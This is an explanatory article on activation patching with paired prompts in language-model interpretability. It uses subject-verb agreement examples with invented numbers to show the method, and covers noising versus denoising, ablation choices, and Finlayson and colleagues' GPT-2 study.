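# Activation patching with paired prompts: finding the features that make a language model choose one token over another

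## Language models, their internal activations and pairs of prompts

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a particular output. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, replaces a single internal value with the value from the same part of the model on a slightly different prompt, lets the computation finish, and measures how much the output changes. A large change means that the part carries information that differs between the two prompts and affects the output. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies how networks compute their outputs.

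English subject-verb agreement is a common test case. After "The teacher", a competent model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" as the next word, and after "The teachers" it should give "are" the higher probability. Grammar determines the right answer, changing one word of the prompt reverses it, and the test only has to compare two possible next words.

### Agreement and distractors

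An English verb agrees with its subject, which need not be the nearest noun. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The key to the cabinets is next to the coins". A model that matched each verb to the most recent noun would produce "are" instead of "is". The word "cabinets" is a distractor, a noun near the subject and verb whose number may differ from the subject's. A distractor can also come before the subject. In "The athlete that the managers like", "like" agrees with "managers", and "athlete" is the distractor. Finlayson and colleagues call such nouns attractors and use "distractor" for adverbs such as "gently", but *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses "distractor" for the noun.

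### From tokens to next-token probabilities

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. Pythia-70M, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) shows it splitting "The man I saw yesterday" into five tokens, numbered 510, 637, 309, 3047 and 11066. Less frequent words are split into pieces. For example, Llama 3.1 70B splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The split is not based on grammar. The singular and plural of a common noun are typically separate vocabulary entries, and their numbers don't show that they are forms of one word.

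Each token number selects an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers in Pythia-70M. The layers of the model transform this vector, and a final step called unembedding converts the result into one score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

P(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary

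The divisor is the same for every token, so it cancels when a researcher compares two of them:

log P("are") − log P("is") = logit("are") − logit("is")

A difference of 0 means the two words are equally probable, and a difference of 2 means "are" is about 7.4 times as probable as "is". Agreement studies often use this difference as their metric, the number used to score the output. The model computes a prediction at every token position, but only the prediction at the last position is for the next word.

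### The residual stream, attention heads and MLP layers

Between embedding and unembedding, the model keeps one running vector per token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers exchange information only through it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector that reaches the unembedding is a plain sum:

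final vector = embedding + attention output of layer 1 + MLP output of layer 1 + attention output of layer 2 + …

Pythia-70M has six layers, so its sum has thirteen terms. An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the model computes. A component is any part whose activation a researcher can overwrite, such as one attention head at one token position. Overwriting one term of the sum doesn't change the terms before it, but later layers compute their outputs from the altered total.

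The attention output of a layer comes from several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream. It scores that position and every earlier one by taking the dot product of the current position's query with each key, then normalises the scores into weights that add up to one. The head sums the value vectors in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position. Later positions get a weight of zero, so information moves only from left to right.

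An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are neurons in the narrow sense. Some papers use "neuron" for any coordinate of any activation vector, and this difference affects results.

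Attention is therefore the only way information moves from one token position to another. After "The man I saw yesterday", the model predicts the verb at "yesterday", but "man", which determines whether the verb is singular or plural, is three tokens back. Before testing the model, Solinsky and Pakhomov expected that the vector at "man" would carry a marker for singular, and that some head at "yesterday" would give a high weight to "man" and copy the marker across. The marker would then raise the logits of "is" and other singular verbs by increasing the dot product between the final vector and their unembedding vectors. "The teacher" needs no such transfer because the subject is the last token.

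In practice, information about the subject's number can take a less direct route to the verb. Lasri and colleagues blocked attention in BERT, an older model that predicts a masked word from the words on both sides of it. Agreement accuracy fell by about 10% when they stopped the verb's position from attending to the subject, and by up to about 40% when they stopped every position from doing so. Much of the information about number evidently reaches the verb through other words in the sentence.

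### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which complicates the natural approach of examining neurons one by one to find the part of a model that tracks plural subjects. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Solinsky and Pakhomov mention one in an image classifier that is highly active on pictures of lipstick and on pictures of wild boars. Patching a polysemantic neuron may change several things at once, and the result is then hard to interpret.

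The leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks, trained on synthetic data, that represent more features than they have dimensions when each feature is rarely present. A feature here is a direction in activation space, with a strength on each token. If there are more directions than coordinates, each coordinate must contribute to several directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis in large language models, and cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to give each feature its own.

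Another reason not to expect meaningful coordinates in the residual stream is that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that use it, and get a model with identical behaviour, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The entries of an MLP layer's middle vector, called neurons, do have a special status, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 of these neurons were enough to account for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on agreement, which is about as few as with the best learned features. When they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead, the sets had to be roughly 100 times larger. So the common claim that neurons are the wrong unit looks too strong, at least for locating causes, although the neurons in a small set can still be hard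 to describe in words.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for finding features that are easier to describe. It is a separate network, which researchers train on a large number of activations from one place in the model. It rewrites each activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + b + error

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, the same for every input. Each fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current token, and nearly all of the strengths are zero. The vector b is a constant offset, and the error is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training typically minimises the squared size of the error plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, so that the SAE reconstructs the activation accurately with few features at a time. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for Pythia-70M with 32,768 features,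 64 times as many as the activation has numbers. The errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. Because these errors are not negligible, they keep the error as a separate term. This makes the equation exact, so a researcher can change one fᵢ, recompute the sum, and give the model an activation that is otherwise unchanged.

In an example with invented numbers, the decomposition at "teachers" might contain a "plural noun" feature at strength 3 and an "occupation" feature at strength 2. At "teacher", the plural feature drops to 0 and the occupation feature stays at 2. Patching only the plural feature changes the noun's number without changing the occupation, which would not be possible by patching a neuron that mixed the two.

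Researchers name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, so the name is a guess about what the feature tracks. Crowdworkers hired by Marks and colleagues rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. However, SAE features are not a unique or complete inventory. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can recover substantially different features. They also describe absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs, so that a feature for "starts with S" stays inactive on "short". A feature labelled "plural noun" may therefore miss some plural nouns.

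### Why a correlation with plural subjects is not enough

A language model may not use a feature to produce "are" even if that feature is active on every plural subject in a large sample and on no singular one. The feature might track the final "s" and matter only for spelling, or no later layer might depend on it.

In probing, an older method, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as grammatical number, from a model's activations, and takes high accuracy as a sign that the activations encode the property. Finlayson and colleagues object that this evidence is only correlational, and that the classifier may have learned the task on its own. Lasri and colleagues distinguish a spurious encoding, which a classifier can find but the model may not use, from a functional one, which the model does use.

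Their experiment on BERT shows that a model can encode information without using it. Simple linear classifiers recovered grammatical number almost perfectly from the vectors of nouns and of verbs, at every layer. The researchers then erased the directions that the classifiers relied on. Erasing the noun directions at the subject noun damaged agreement, but erasing the verb directions there did not, although those directions identify number very well on verbs. Solinsky and Pakhomov found something similar in Pythia-70M, where only some of the features that mark plural nouns affect the verb when altered. Researchers therefore have to change an encoding and observe the output to learn whether the model uses it.

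### What the second prompt adds

The least selective such change is ablation, which replaces an activation with zero or with its average. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain its drawback with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations reflect several facts: the text is English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the sentence states a location. Ablating a component worsens the model's prediction if the component matters for any of these facts, whereas a second prompt lets the researcher study one of them. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that process the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence identifies those that process the language.

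The agreement pair works the same way. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, "The teacher", and replaces an activation with its value from the patch prompt, "The teachers". Both prompts are in English, begin with the same article and concern the same occupation. A component that tracks only these shared properties has about the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes almost nothing. At the token "The", the activations are identical because that position receives no information from later tokens, so patching there changes nothing.

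How well the difference is isolated depends on the pair of prompts. "Teacher" and "teachers" differ in spelling as well as in number, and both refer to people, so one pair is not enough to distinguish a feature for plural nouns from a feature for plural human nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov found what appears to be a feature of the second kind. Researchers therefore average over many pairs. Arora and colleagues, for example, used 300 pairs for each sentence type to select neurons and another 40 to test the selection.

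### Origin and names

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001) developed to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a patient who gives up tobacco, where the analyst asks whether the change in health depends on how the patient used to take in nicotine. In a language model, the change of prompt is the treatment, a component is the intermediate variable, and the probabilities of the next token are the outcome. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trace the method's move into language models from Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe to alter a network's activations in 2018, to Vig and colleagues, who popularised causal scores for single neurons and attention heads in 2020.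 Activation patching, or something very close to it, is also called interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal tracing. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using "causal tracing", which is ambiguous because it first referred to a variant that adds random noise to the embeddings of a single prompt. They call the patch prompt the "source" and the clean prompt the "destination", while papers that patch in order to break a correct answer often call the patch prompt "corrupted".

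## One patch step by step: "The teacher" and "The teachers"

The teacher example comes from Marks and colleagues, who score a component by how far patching it moves the metric. The clean prompt is "The teacher", the patch prompt is "The teachers", and the metric is

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

For a component with activation a, the score is the indirect effect:

IE = m(clean prompt, with a set to its patch value) − m(clean prompt)

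The patch value is the value that a takes when the model processes "The teachers". In a 2025 talk, Marks and colleagues call the replacement "swap-number", because it sets a to the value it would have if the subject had the opposite number. The effect is indirect in the sense used in mediation analysis. The patch changes the noun's number for only one component, so any change in the output must come through that component.

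### The three passes

Let a be the strength of a "plural noun" feature in the residual stream at the noun, after layer 3 of a six-layer model. The feature has strength 3 on "teachers" and 0 on "teacher". These strengths and the corresponding values of m are invented.

1. Run the model on the patch prompt and store a, which is 3. The metric is +2.4.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, where a is 0, and record the metric, which is −2.0.
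3. Run the model on the clean prompt again. Layers 1 to 3 compute exactly what they computed before. Then set a to 3, which adds three times the feature's direction to the vector at "teacher", and let layers 4 to 6 and the unembedding compute from the altered vector. The metric is now −0.4.

The indirect effect is −0.4 − (−2.0) = +1.6.

In the last pass, the layers after the patch compute new outputs from a vector that differs from the clean one in a single feature. The indirect effect therefore includes every route from the feature to the prediction, both directly through the residual stream to the unembedding and through later heads and MLP layers. To separate these routes, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which sends the new value to one chosen later component and the old value to all the others. Ordinary patching can't distinguish a component that acts through a second component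 from one that acts directly while the second amplifies it.

If a researcher replaces the whole vector at "teacher" with the one at "teachers" after any layer, the metric must be exactly +2.4. The activations at "The" are the same for both prompts, so from that layer on the model repeats its computation for "The teachers". Because the result is known in advance, this patch is a convenient test of the code.

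In a longer sentence, the same coarse patch shows where the relevant information is at each layer. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda applied it to GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, on indirect object identification. The model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". The other prompt has "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". In the early layers, only a patch at the name before "gave", the one word that differs, changed the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token without passing through the words in between. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches like these, then patching single heads, neurons or features, and using path patching last.

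A researcher runs the first two passes once per pair of prompts but repeats the third for every component. This is slow for models with hundreds of thousands of features, so many studies estimate the effects from gradients instead.

### Reading the result

The metric is a difference of logarithms, so exponentiating it gives odds.

| Run | m | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | −2.0 | "is" 7.4 times as probable as "are" |
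| Patch prompt | +2.4 | "are" 11 times as probable as "is" |
| Clean prompt with the feature patched | −0.4 | "is" 1.5 times as probable as "are" |

An indirect effect of +1.6 means the patch multiplies the odds of "are" against "is" by about 5. Changing the prompt itself moves the metric by 4.4 and multiplies the odds by about 81. The model still prefers "is" after the patch, so a researcher who recorded only the more probable verb would see no effect.

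To compare pairs of prompts with different gaps, researchers often divide the effect by the gap:

normalised effect = IE / (m(patch prompt) − m(clean prompt)) = 1.6 / 4.4 ≈ 36%

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise in this way and note that the result typically lies between 0 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it can fall outside this range, because a patch can overshoot or push the output in the opposite direction. In the example, a patched metric of +3.0 would give a normalised effect of 114%, and one of −2.6 would give −14%. The ratio is unreliable when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, since the divisor is then close to zero.

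The percentages of different components also don't have to add up to 100%. Patching the whole vector at "teacher" gives 100% after each of the six layers, because each of these vectors carries everything that the next one depends on. A score of 36% therefore means that patching that component alone covers 36% of the distance, and the other components need not account for the remaining 64%.

A positive effect means that the patch moved the prediction toward the verb that fits the patch prompt, but the component doesn't necessarily promote "are". A feature that marks singular nouns and raises "is" would also give a positive effect, because its patch value is 0 and patching it removes support for "is". A researcher has to look at the two stored values to tell these cases apart. An effect near zero can mean that the activation is the same on both prompts, that later layers ignore the difference,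 or that something else compensates for it.

Effects can also be negative. Heimersheim and Nanda mention attention heads that consistently work against the right answer, so patching them improves the model's performance. They consider these heads an unsolved problem for judging circuits, because a circuit that omits them can appear to perform as well as the full model, or better, while missing half of the helpful components.

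The metric is a difference between two verbs partly to exclude irrelevant effects. A component that makes verbs in general more probable raises "is" and "are" alike and leaves m unchanged. But Nanda's forum post *how to think about activation patching* warns that when the two prompts have opposite answers, a patch can move the metric about halfway just by damaging the model. If the damage made the two verbs equally probable, m would rise from −2.0 to 0, which is 45% of the gap and more than the 36% in the example.

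Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two log probabilities separately. Suppose that on the clean prompt log P("is") is −1.5 and log P("are") is −3.5. If the patch changes them to −2.3 and −2.7, the model has shifted probability from "is" to "are", as one would expect from a feature for number. If log P("is") instead falls to −3.1 and log P("are") stays at −3.5, the metric is the same, −0.4, but "are" is no more likely than before. This second result is weaker evidence for a plural feature because the patch may only have done damage, although a feature could also act by suppressing "is".

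### Many pairs, with matching token positions

On a single pair of prompts, one verb may have a higher logit for reasons unrelated to the subject. In Nanda's example with the two names, a constant term in GPT-2 small raised the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the total difference of 3. Running each pair in both directions, with each prompt used once as the clean one, cancels this bias in the average.

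The invented numbers contain a small bias of this sort. A model would produce values of −2.0 and +2.4 if it favoured "are" by a constant 0.2 and each prompt shifted the value by 2.2 in its own direction. A constant bias cancels out of the indirect effect even for one pair, because the effect is a difference. Swapping the prompts still helps when the bias isn't constant, for example when a patch has a larger effect on plural prompts than on singular ones.

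When the prompts swap roles, the metric has to be reversed too. With "The parents" as the clean prompt, Marks and colleagues take the score of "is" minus the score of "are", so a positive effect always means movement toward the patch prompt's verb. If they kept the same order for both directions, a useful component would have positive effects on half of the pairs and negative effects on the other half, and the average could be close to zero.

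They average the effects over all pairs. When the sentences follow a template, they treat the same feature at two token positions as two separate components, so a plural feature gets one score at the subject and another at the last word of a relative clause. In ordinary text, the fifth word of one sentence doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another, so they add up a feature's effects over all positions before averaging.

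Patching copies a value from one position in a prompt to the same position in the other, such as from second token to second token, so the positions must correspond. If some other noun were one token in the singular but two in the plural, the second position would hold a whole noun in one prompt and a fragment in the other. The patch would then mix the difference in number with the difference between a whole word and a fragment, and every later token would be shifted by one position.

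Recent studies avoid this by restricting their vocabulary. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses only nouns and verbs that are single tokens in both singular and plural, in pairs of prompts that differ only in the subject's number. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts from 32,000 prompts, built from ten sentence templates, 40 subject nouns and 20 distractor nouns, with each noun in both singular and plural. It keeps only examples that have the same token length and corresponding words in the same positions. Its control prompt changes the number of the distractor instead of the subject. The correct verb stays the same, which helps distinguish a feature that responds to any plural noun from one that responds to the subject.

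Because tokenizers tend to split less frequent words, these restrictions limit the results mostly to common nouns with regular plurals. Using only "is" and "are" limits the results further, since a component could affect these two words without affecting plural verbs in general.

### Patching in the opposite direction

A researcher can also run the model on "The teachers" and insert a value from "The teacher". Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions noising and denoising. Noising inserts a value from the patch prompt into the run on the clean prompt to test what breaks the clean behaviour. Denoising inserts a value from the clean prompt into the run on the patch prompt to test what restores it. The indirect effect defined above uses noising. Zhang and Nanda use denoising, with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the patch prompt.

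Both prompts are ordinary English and each has a right answer, although the names suggest that one is defective. The patching direction can still affect the result, because the rest of the model is processing a singular noun in one case and a plural noun in the other. Suppose that setting the plural feature to 0 in the run on "The teachers" lowers the metric from +2.4 to +0.3. This change of 2.1 toward "is" covers 48% of the gap, compared with 36% in the noising direction.

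Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions measure different quantities. Their starting point is that the residual stream always carries information around the patched component. They call everything that gets past it in this way the bypass. Denoising measures the effect of the component while the bypass has its values from the patch prompt. Noising measures the same effect while the bypass has its values from the clean prompt. They call the difference an interaction:

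interaction = noising effect − denoising effect = 1.6 − 2.1 = −0.5

They also show what limits its size:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in the bypass) × (maximum curvature of the metric)

The changes are the lengths of the difference vectors between the two prompts, and the curvature describes how far the metric departs from a linear function of the residual stream. If the later layers acted linearly, the two directions would always agree. They also nearly agree when the two prompts produce similar activations.

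Agreement pairs are of that kind, since only one word changes and only in number. Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored every attention head in GPT-2 small in both directions, and on agreement the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was only 0.15 for a version of the names task in GPT-2 medium, where the second prompt contained three unrelated names, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for a task in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year. So the direction hardly matters for ranking heads on agreement, but it can matter a lot on other tasks. However, the agreement result covers only individual heads, and a few of them could still rank very differently in the two directions despite the high overall correlation.

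### When either of two features suffices, and when both are needed

The directions differ most when components combine like logic gates, a case Heimersheim and Nanda use to explain the difference. Suppose "The teacher" activates two features, A and B, which are both inactive on "The teachers", and a later neuron depends on them and makes the model prefer "is". In the OR case either feature is enough to activate the neuron, while in the AND case it takes both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third arrangement, in which the contributions add up. With the earlier invented values, the metric would be as follows.

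| Run | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Clean prompt, A removed | −2.0 | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| Clean prompt, A and B removed | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| Patch prompt | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| Patch prompt, A restored | −2.0 | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| Patch prompt, A and B restored | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

In the OR case, removing A from the clean run changes nothing because B is still there, and removing B changes nothing because A is still there. A researcher who noised one component at a time would give both features a score of zero and conclude that neither is involved. Denoising finds both at once, because restoring either one recovers the whole effect. In the AND case the positions are reversed: removing either feature destroys the preference for "is", while restoring one without the other achieves nothing. When the contributions add up, each feature scores 2.2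 in both directions. (Readers who look up Heimersheim and Nanda's account of the OR case should know that it has "denoising" in two places where the argument requires "noising".)

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the OR problem to the theory of causation behind the method. On David Lewis's account, an event depends causally on another if it would occur with the other and would not occur without it. When two causes are each sufficient, which philosophers call overdetermination, the effect still occurs if either one is removed, so it depends causally on neither. This is a serious weakness for noising, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe as the current default for measuring the importance of components.

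Trained models appear to contain all three arrangements. Chen and colleagues searched for the connections that GPT-2 small uses for the names task, once by noising and once by denoising. They classed a connection as AND if they found it only by noising, as OR if they found it only by denoising, and as additive if they found it both ways. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. Removing one OR connection shifted them little. Removing one AND connection shifted them about as much as removing two, while removing two additive connections shifted them clearly more than removing one.

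The first of these results partly follows from how they sorted the connections, since they called a connection OR when noising had already missed it. The comparison between one and two AND connections is better evidence. Additive connections also end up in the wrong class if the search in one direction keeps more connections than the search in the other, so Chen and colleagues keep the two sets about equal in size.

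They recommend running both directions and combining the results. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined search missed fewer alternatives. Run on its own, the combined circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the noising circuit. The second direction is therefore mainly useful for finding every component involved, and less useful for finding just one set of components that works.

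### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising shows which activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising shows which are sufficient to restore it. An activation can be sufficient without being necessary, as each feature is in the OR case, or necessary without being sufficient, as each is in the AND case.

They illustrate the rule with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The other prompt consists of random words. Noising finds every part of the circuit: the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds the neuron but not the head.

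The neuron's stored value already reflects all the earlier computation on the clean prompt, so inserting it into the other run restores the answer even though the earlier components there are still processing random words. A successful denoising patch therefore doesn't show that the component produces the behaviour by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda say that components which restore a behaviour form a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points through which all the relevant information passes. In the teacher example, the vector at the noun after the last layer is sufficient in this sense, but knowing this doesn't explain how the model recognises a plural.

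They also distinguish exploring from confirming. To explore, a researcher patches one component at a time and uses prompts that differ in few respects, so that each effect is easy to interpret. Small differences also make denoising more sensitive, which is usually needed, and noising less sensitive. To confirm a proposed circuit, a researcher uses prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, patches all the components outside it at once, and checks that the behaviour remains. A circuit that passes may still be larger than necessary, since the test shows only that its components are enough.

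Both words also apply only to the prompts in the experiment. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that an intervention is evidence that changing an activation changes the output under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found the one mechanism responsible or that the result will hold on new inputs. In the teacher example, an effect of +1.6 shows that the plural feature can shift the choice of verb after this noun. Other features might do so equally well, and the same feature might have no effect when a relative clause separates the noun from the verb.

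### Replacing an activation with zero or with its average

Ablation follows the same steps, except that the new value doesn't come from a second prompt. When Marks and colleagues have only one prompt to work with, they set the activation to zero and define the effect as

IE = m(prompt, with a set to 0) − m(prompt)

The choice of new value can change which features appear to matter. Suppose a researcher studies "The teacher" and averages each feature over a sample of prompts in which half of the nouns are plural and half name an occupation. The model has a plural feature, with strength 3 whenever it is active, and an occupation feature, with strength 2. The new values would be as follows.

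| Feature | On "The teacher" | Zero | Average | From "The teachers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Occupation | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Zero ablation can't detect the plural feature on this prompt because the feature is already inactive. It does change the occupation feature, so it may give a score to something unrelated to number. Using the values from the second prompt changes the plural feature and leaves the occupation feature alone. Using the average changes both, the plural feature by half as much as the second prompt's values do and the occupation feature by half as much as zero ablation does.

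On "The teachers", by contrast, zero ablation and patching would both set the plural feature to zero, its value on "The teacher". Mueller considers zero ablation unprincipled in general, but for this reason makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Zero has no special meaning for a coordinate of the residual stream, and setting the coordinate to zero may give the later layers a vector unlike any they normally receive.

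Averages avoid extreme values, but they depend on the sample. In general text, the occupation feature would rarely be active, so its average would be close to zero. In a sample of only sentences about teachers and doctors, the average would be close to 2, and replacing the feature's value with it would change almost nothing. When Marks and colleagues use averages to test circuits, they take them over the agreement prompts, separately for each token position. This preserves the grammatical template but removes the details of the individual sentence.

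Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using a second prompt rather than either form of ablation in most situations, partly because it tends to keep the activations closer to ones the model normally produces. Mean ablation may set a feature to a value that no prompt produces. If a feature is 0 for some nouns in the sample and 3 for the others, an average of 1.5 matches none of them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also point out that their comparison of noising with denoising has no counterpart for mean ablation, because there is no second prompt on which to run the model in the other direction.

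## Neurons behind verb agreement in GPT-2

In 2021, Finlayson and colleagues used patching with paired prompts to study subject-verb agreement in transformers, the type of model described so far. Earlier causal studies of agreement had examined LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Finlayson and colleagues wanted to know which neurons affect the choice of verb in GPT-2, a family of models OpenAI released in 2019, and whether the same neurons matter in sentences with different structures. The models are small and old by today's standards, and later work has qualified the main conclusion, but researchers still use versions of the same sentences.

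### A method from research on gender bias

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, had developed the method to study gender bias. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". In their worked example, these probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" they were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in the ratio:

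total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

The indirect effect of a neuron is the relative change from patching only that neuron, at the word "nurse".

Finlayson and colleagues kept the patching procedure, the ratio and most of the models. They replaced the gender swap with a number swap, such as "author" to "authors". This change is cleaner because replacing "nurse" with "man" removes the occupation as well as changing the gender.

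The study covered five sizes of GPT-2, from a compressed model with 6 layers to one with 48, and two other models of the period, Transformer-XL and XLNet. In this work, a "neuron" is one coordinate of a layer's output for a word, not a neuron in the middle of an MLP layer. GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 of these coordinates per layer.

### The sentences

The prompts follow six structures. The last word of each example below is the verb that the model has to predict.

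| Structure | Example | Words between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses | 0 |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | 0 |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | 1 |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | 3 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | 3 |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | 4 |

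In the second example, the distractor "friend" comes before the subject, "lawyers". Finlayson and colleagues sampled 300 prompts per structure from templates and a fixed vocabulary. They avoided real text because a model may have learned which words often occur together and could use that to choose a verb without using grammar.

### Ratios compared with log differences

For the prompt "The teacher", the quantity they measured is

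y = P("are") / P("is")

and the effect of a change is the new y divided by the old one, minus 1. Since y is the exponential of the log-probability difference m, the two measures carry the same information about a single pair of prompts:

ratio effect = exp(change in m) − 1

The scales are very different, however. With the invented values from the teacher example, the effects are as follows.

| Change | Change in m | Ratio effect |
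|---|---|---|
| Swap the subject in the prompt | +4.4 | +80 |
| Patch the plural feature | +1.6 | +4.0 |
| Patch a component that works the other way | −1.6 | −0.8 |

The plural feature covers 36% of the distance on the log scale but only 5% on the ratio scale. The ratio is also asymmetric, because it can rise without limit but can't fall by more than 100%. If a neuron moved m by +1.6 on half of the pairs and by −1.6 on the other half, its average effect would be zero on the log scale but clearly positive on the ratio scale. Averages of ratios also depend heavily on the few pairs with the largest changes.

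Vig and colleagues used relative changes because the ratio itself varied greatly between prompts, and they got similar results with several other measures. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which equals m, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and so tend to change this difference by a fixed amount. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) uses a log scale for a related reason, so that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect.

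### Total effects

When the verb directly followed the subject, swapping the subject's number had total effects between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model's size. On a single pair, these values would correspond to changes in m of 6.9 and 8.5, a difference of only 1.6. The gender effects that Vig and colleagues measured were below 250. Models with random weights had total effects near zero, so the preference for the right verb comes from training.

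Larger models did not have consistently larger effects, although earlier studies had found that they choose the right verb more often. Prepositional phrases and relative clauses between subject and verb reduced the effect, while adverbs increased it. Adverbs made both verb forms more probable, especially the correct one. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Distance can't be the main reason for the reduced effect, since two adverbs put as many words between subject and verb as a prepositional phrase does.

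The total effect combines a model's performance on singular and plural subjects. If the margin is the probability of the correct verb divided by that of the incorrect one, then

total effect = margin for singular × margin for plural − 1

In GPT-2 Medium, the margin was larger for plural subjects in every structure, possibly because the plural verb form is the model's default. A plural distractor before the subject, as in "The friends that the lawyer", greatly reduced the margin for singular subjects and greatly increased it for plural ones. The total effect alone does not show this imbalance.

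### Indirect effects by layer

In each layer, Finlayson and colleagues selected the 5% of neurons with the largest indirect effects (about 51 in GPT-2 Medium) and averaged their effects. Averaging over all neurons gave lower values but the same pattern across layers.

When subject and verb were adjacent, the effects kept growing toward the last layers. When anything stood between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the word embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Larger versions of GPT-2 had similar patterns with lower peaks, spread over more layers.

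Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which operates only when the subject and verb are adjacent. They found the same split in Transformer-XL. In XLNet, all sentence structures roughly followed the other pattern. They tentatively attribute this to XLNet's training on many different word orders.

Part of this split may reflect the patch's position. Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the profession word, and the equivalent here is the subject. In "The athlete", the subject is the last token, so even a last-layer patch there can affect the verb. In "The mother behind the cars", the model predicts the verb at "cars", and changing the vector at "mother" can't affect the verb once the last attention layer has read that vector. If Finlayson and colleagues patched at the subject, the effects had to fall to zero by the last layer whenever a word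 separated the subject from the verb, even if the model detected and used number in the same way in both cases. This would also explain why a single adverb had the same result as a whole clause.

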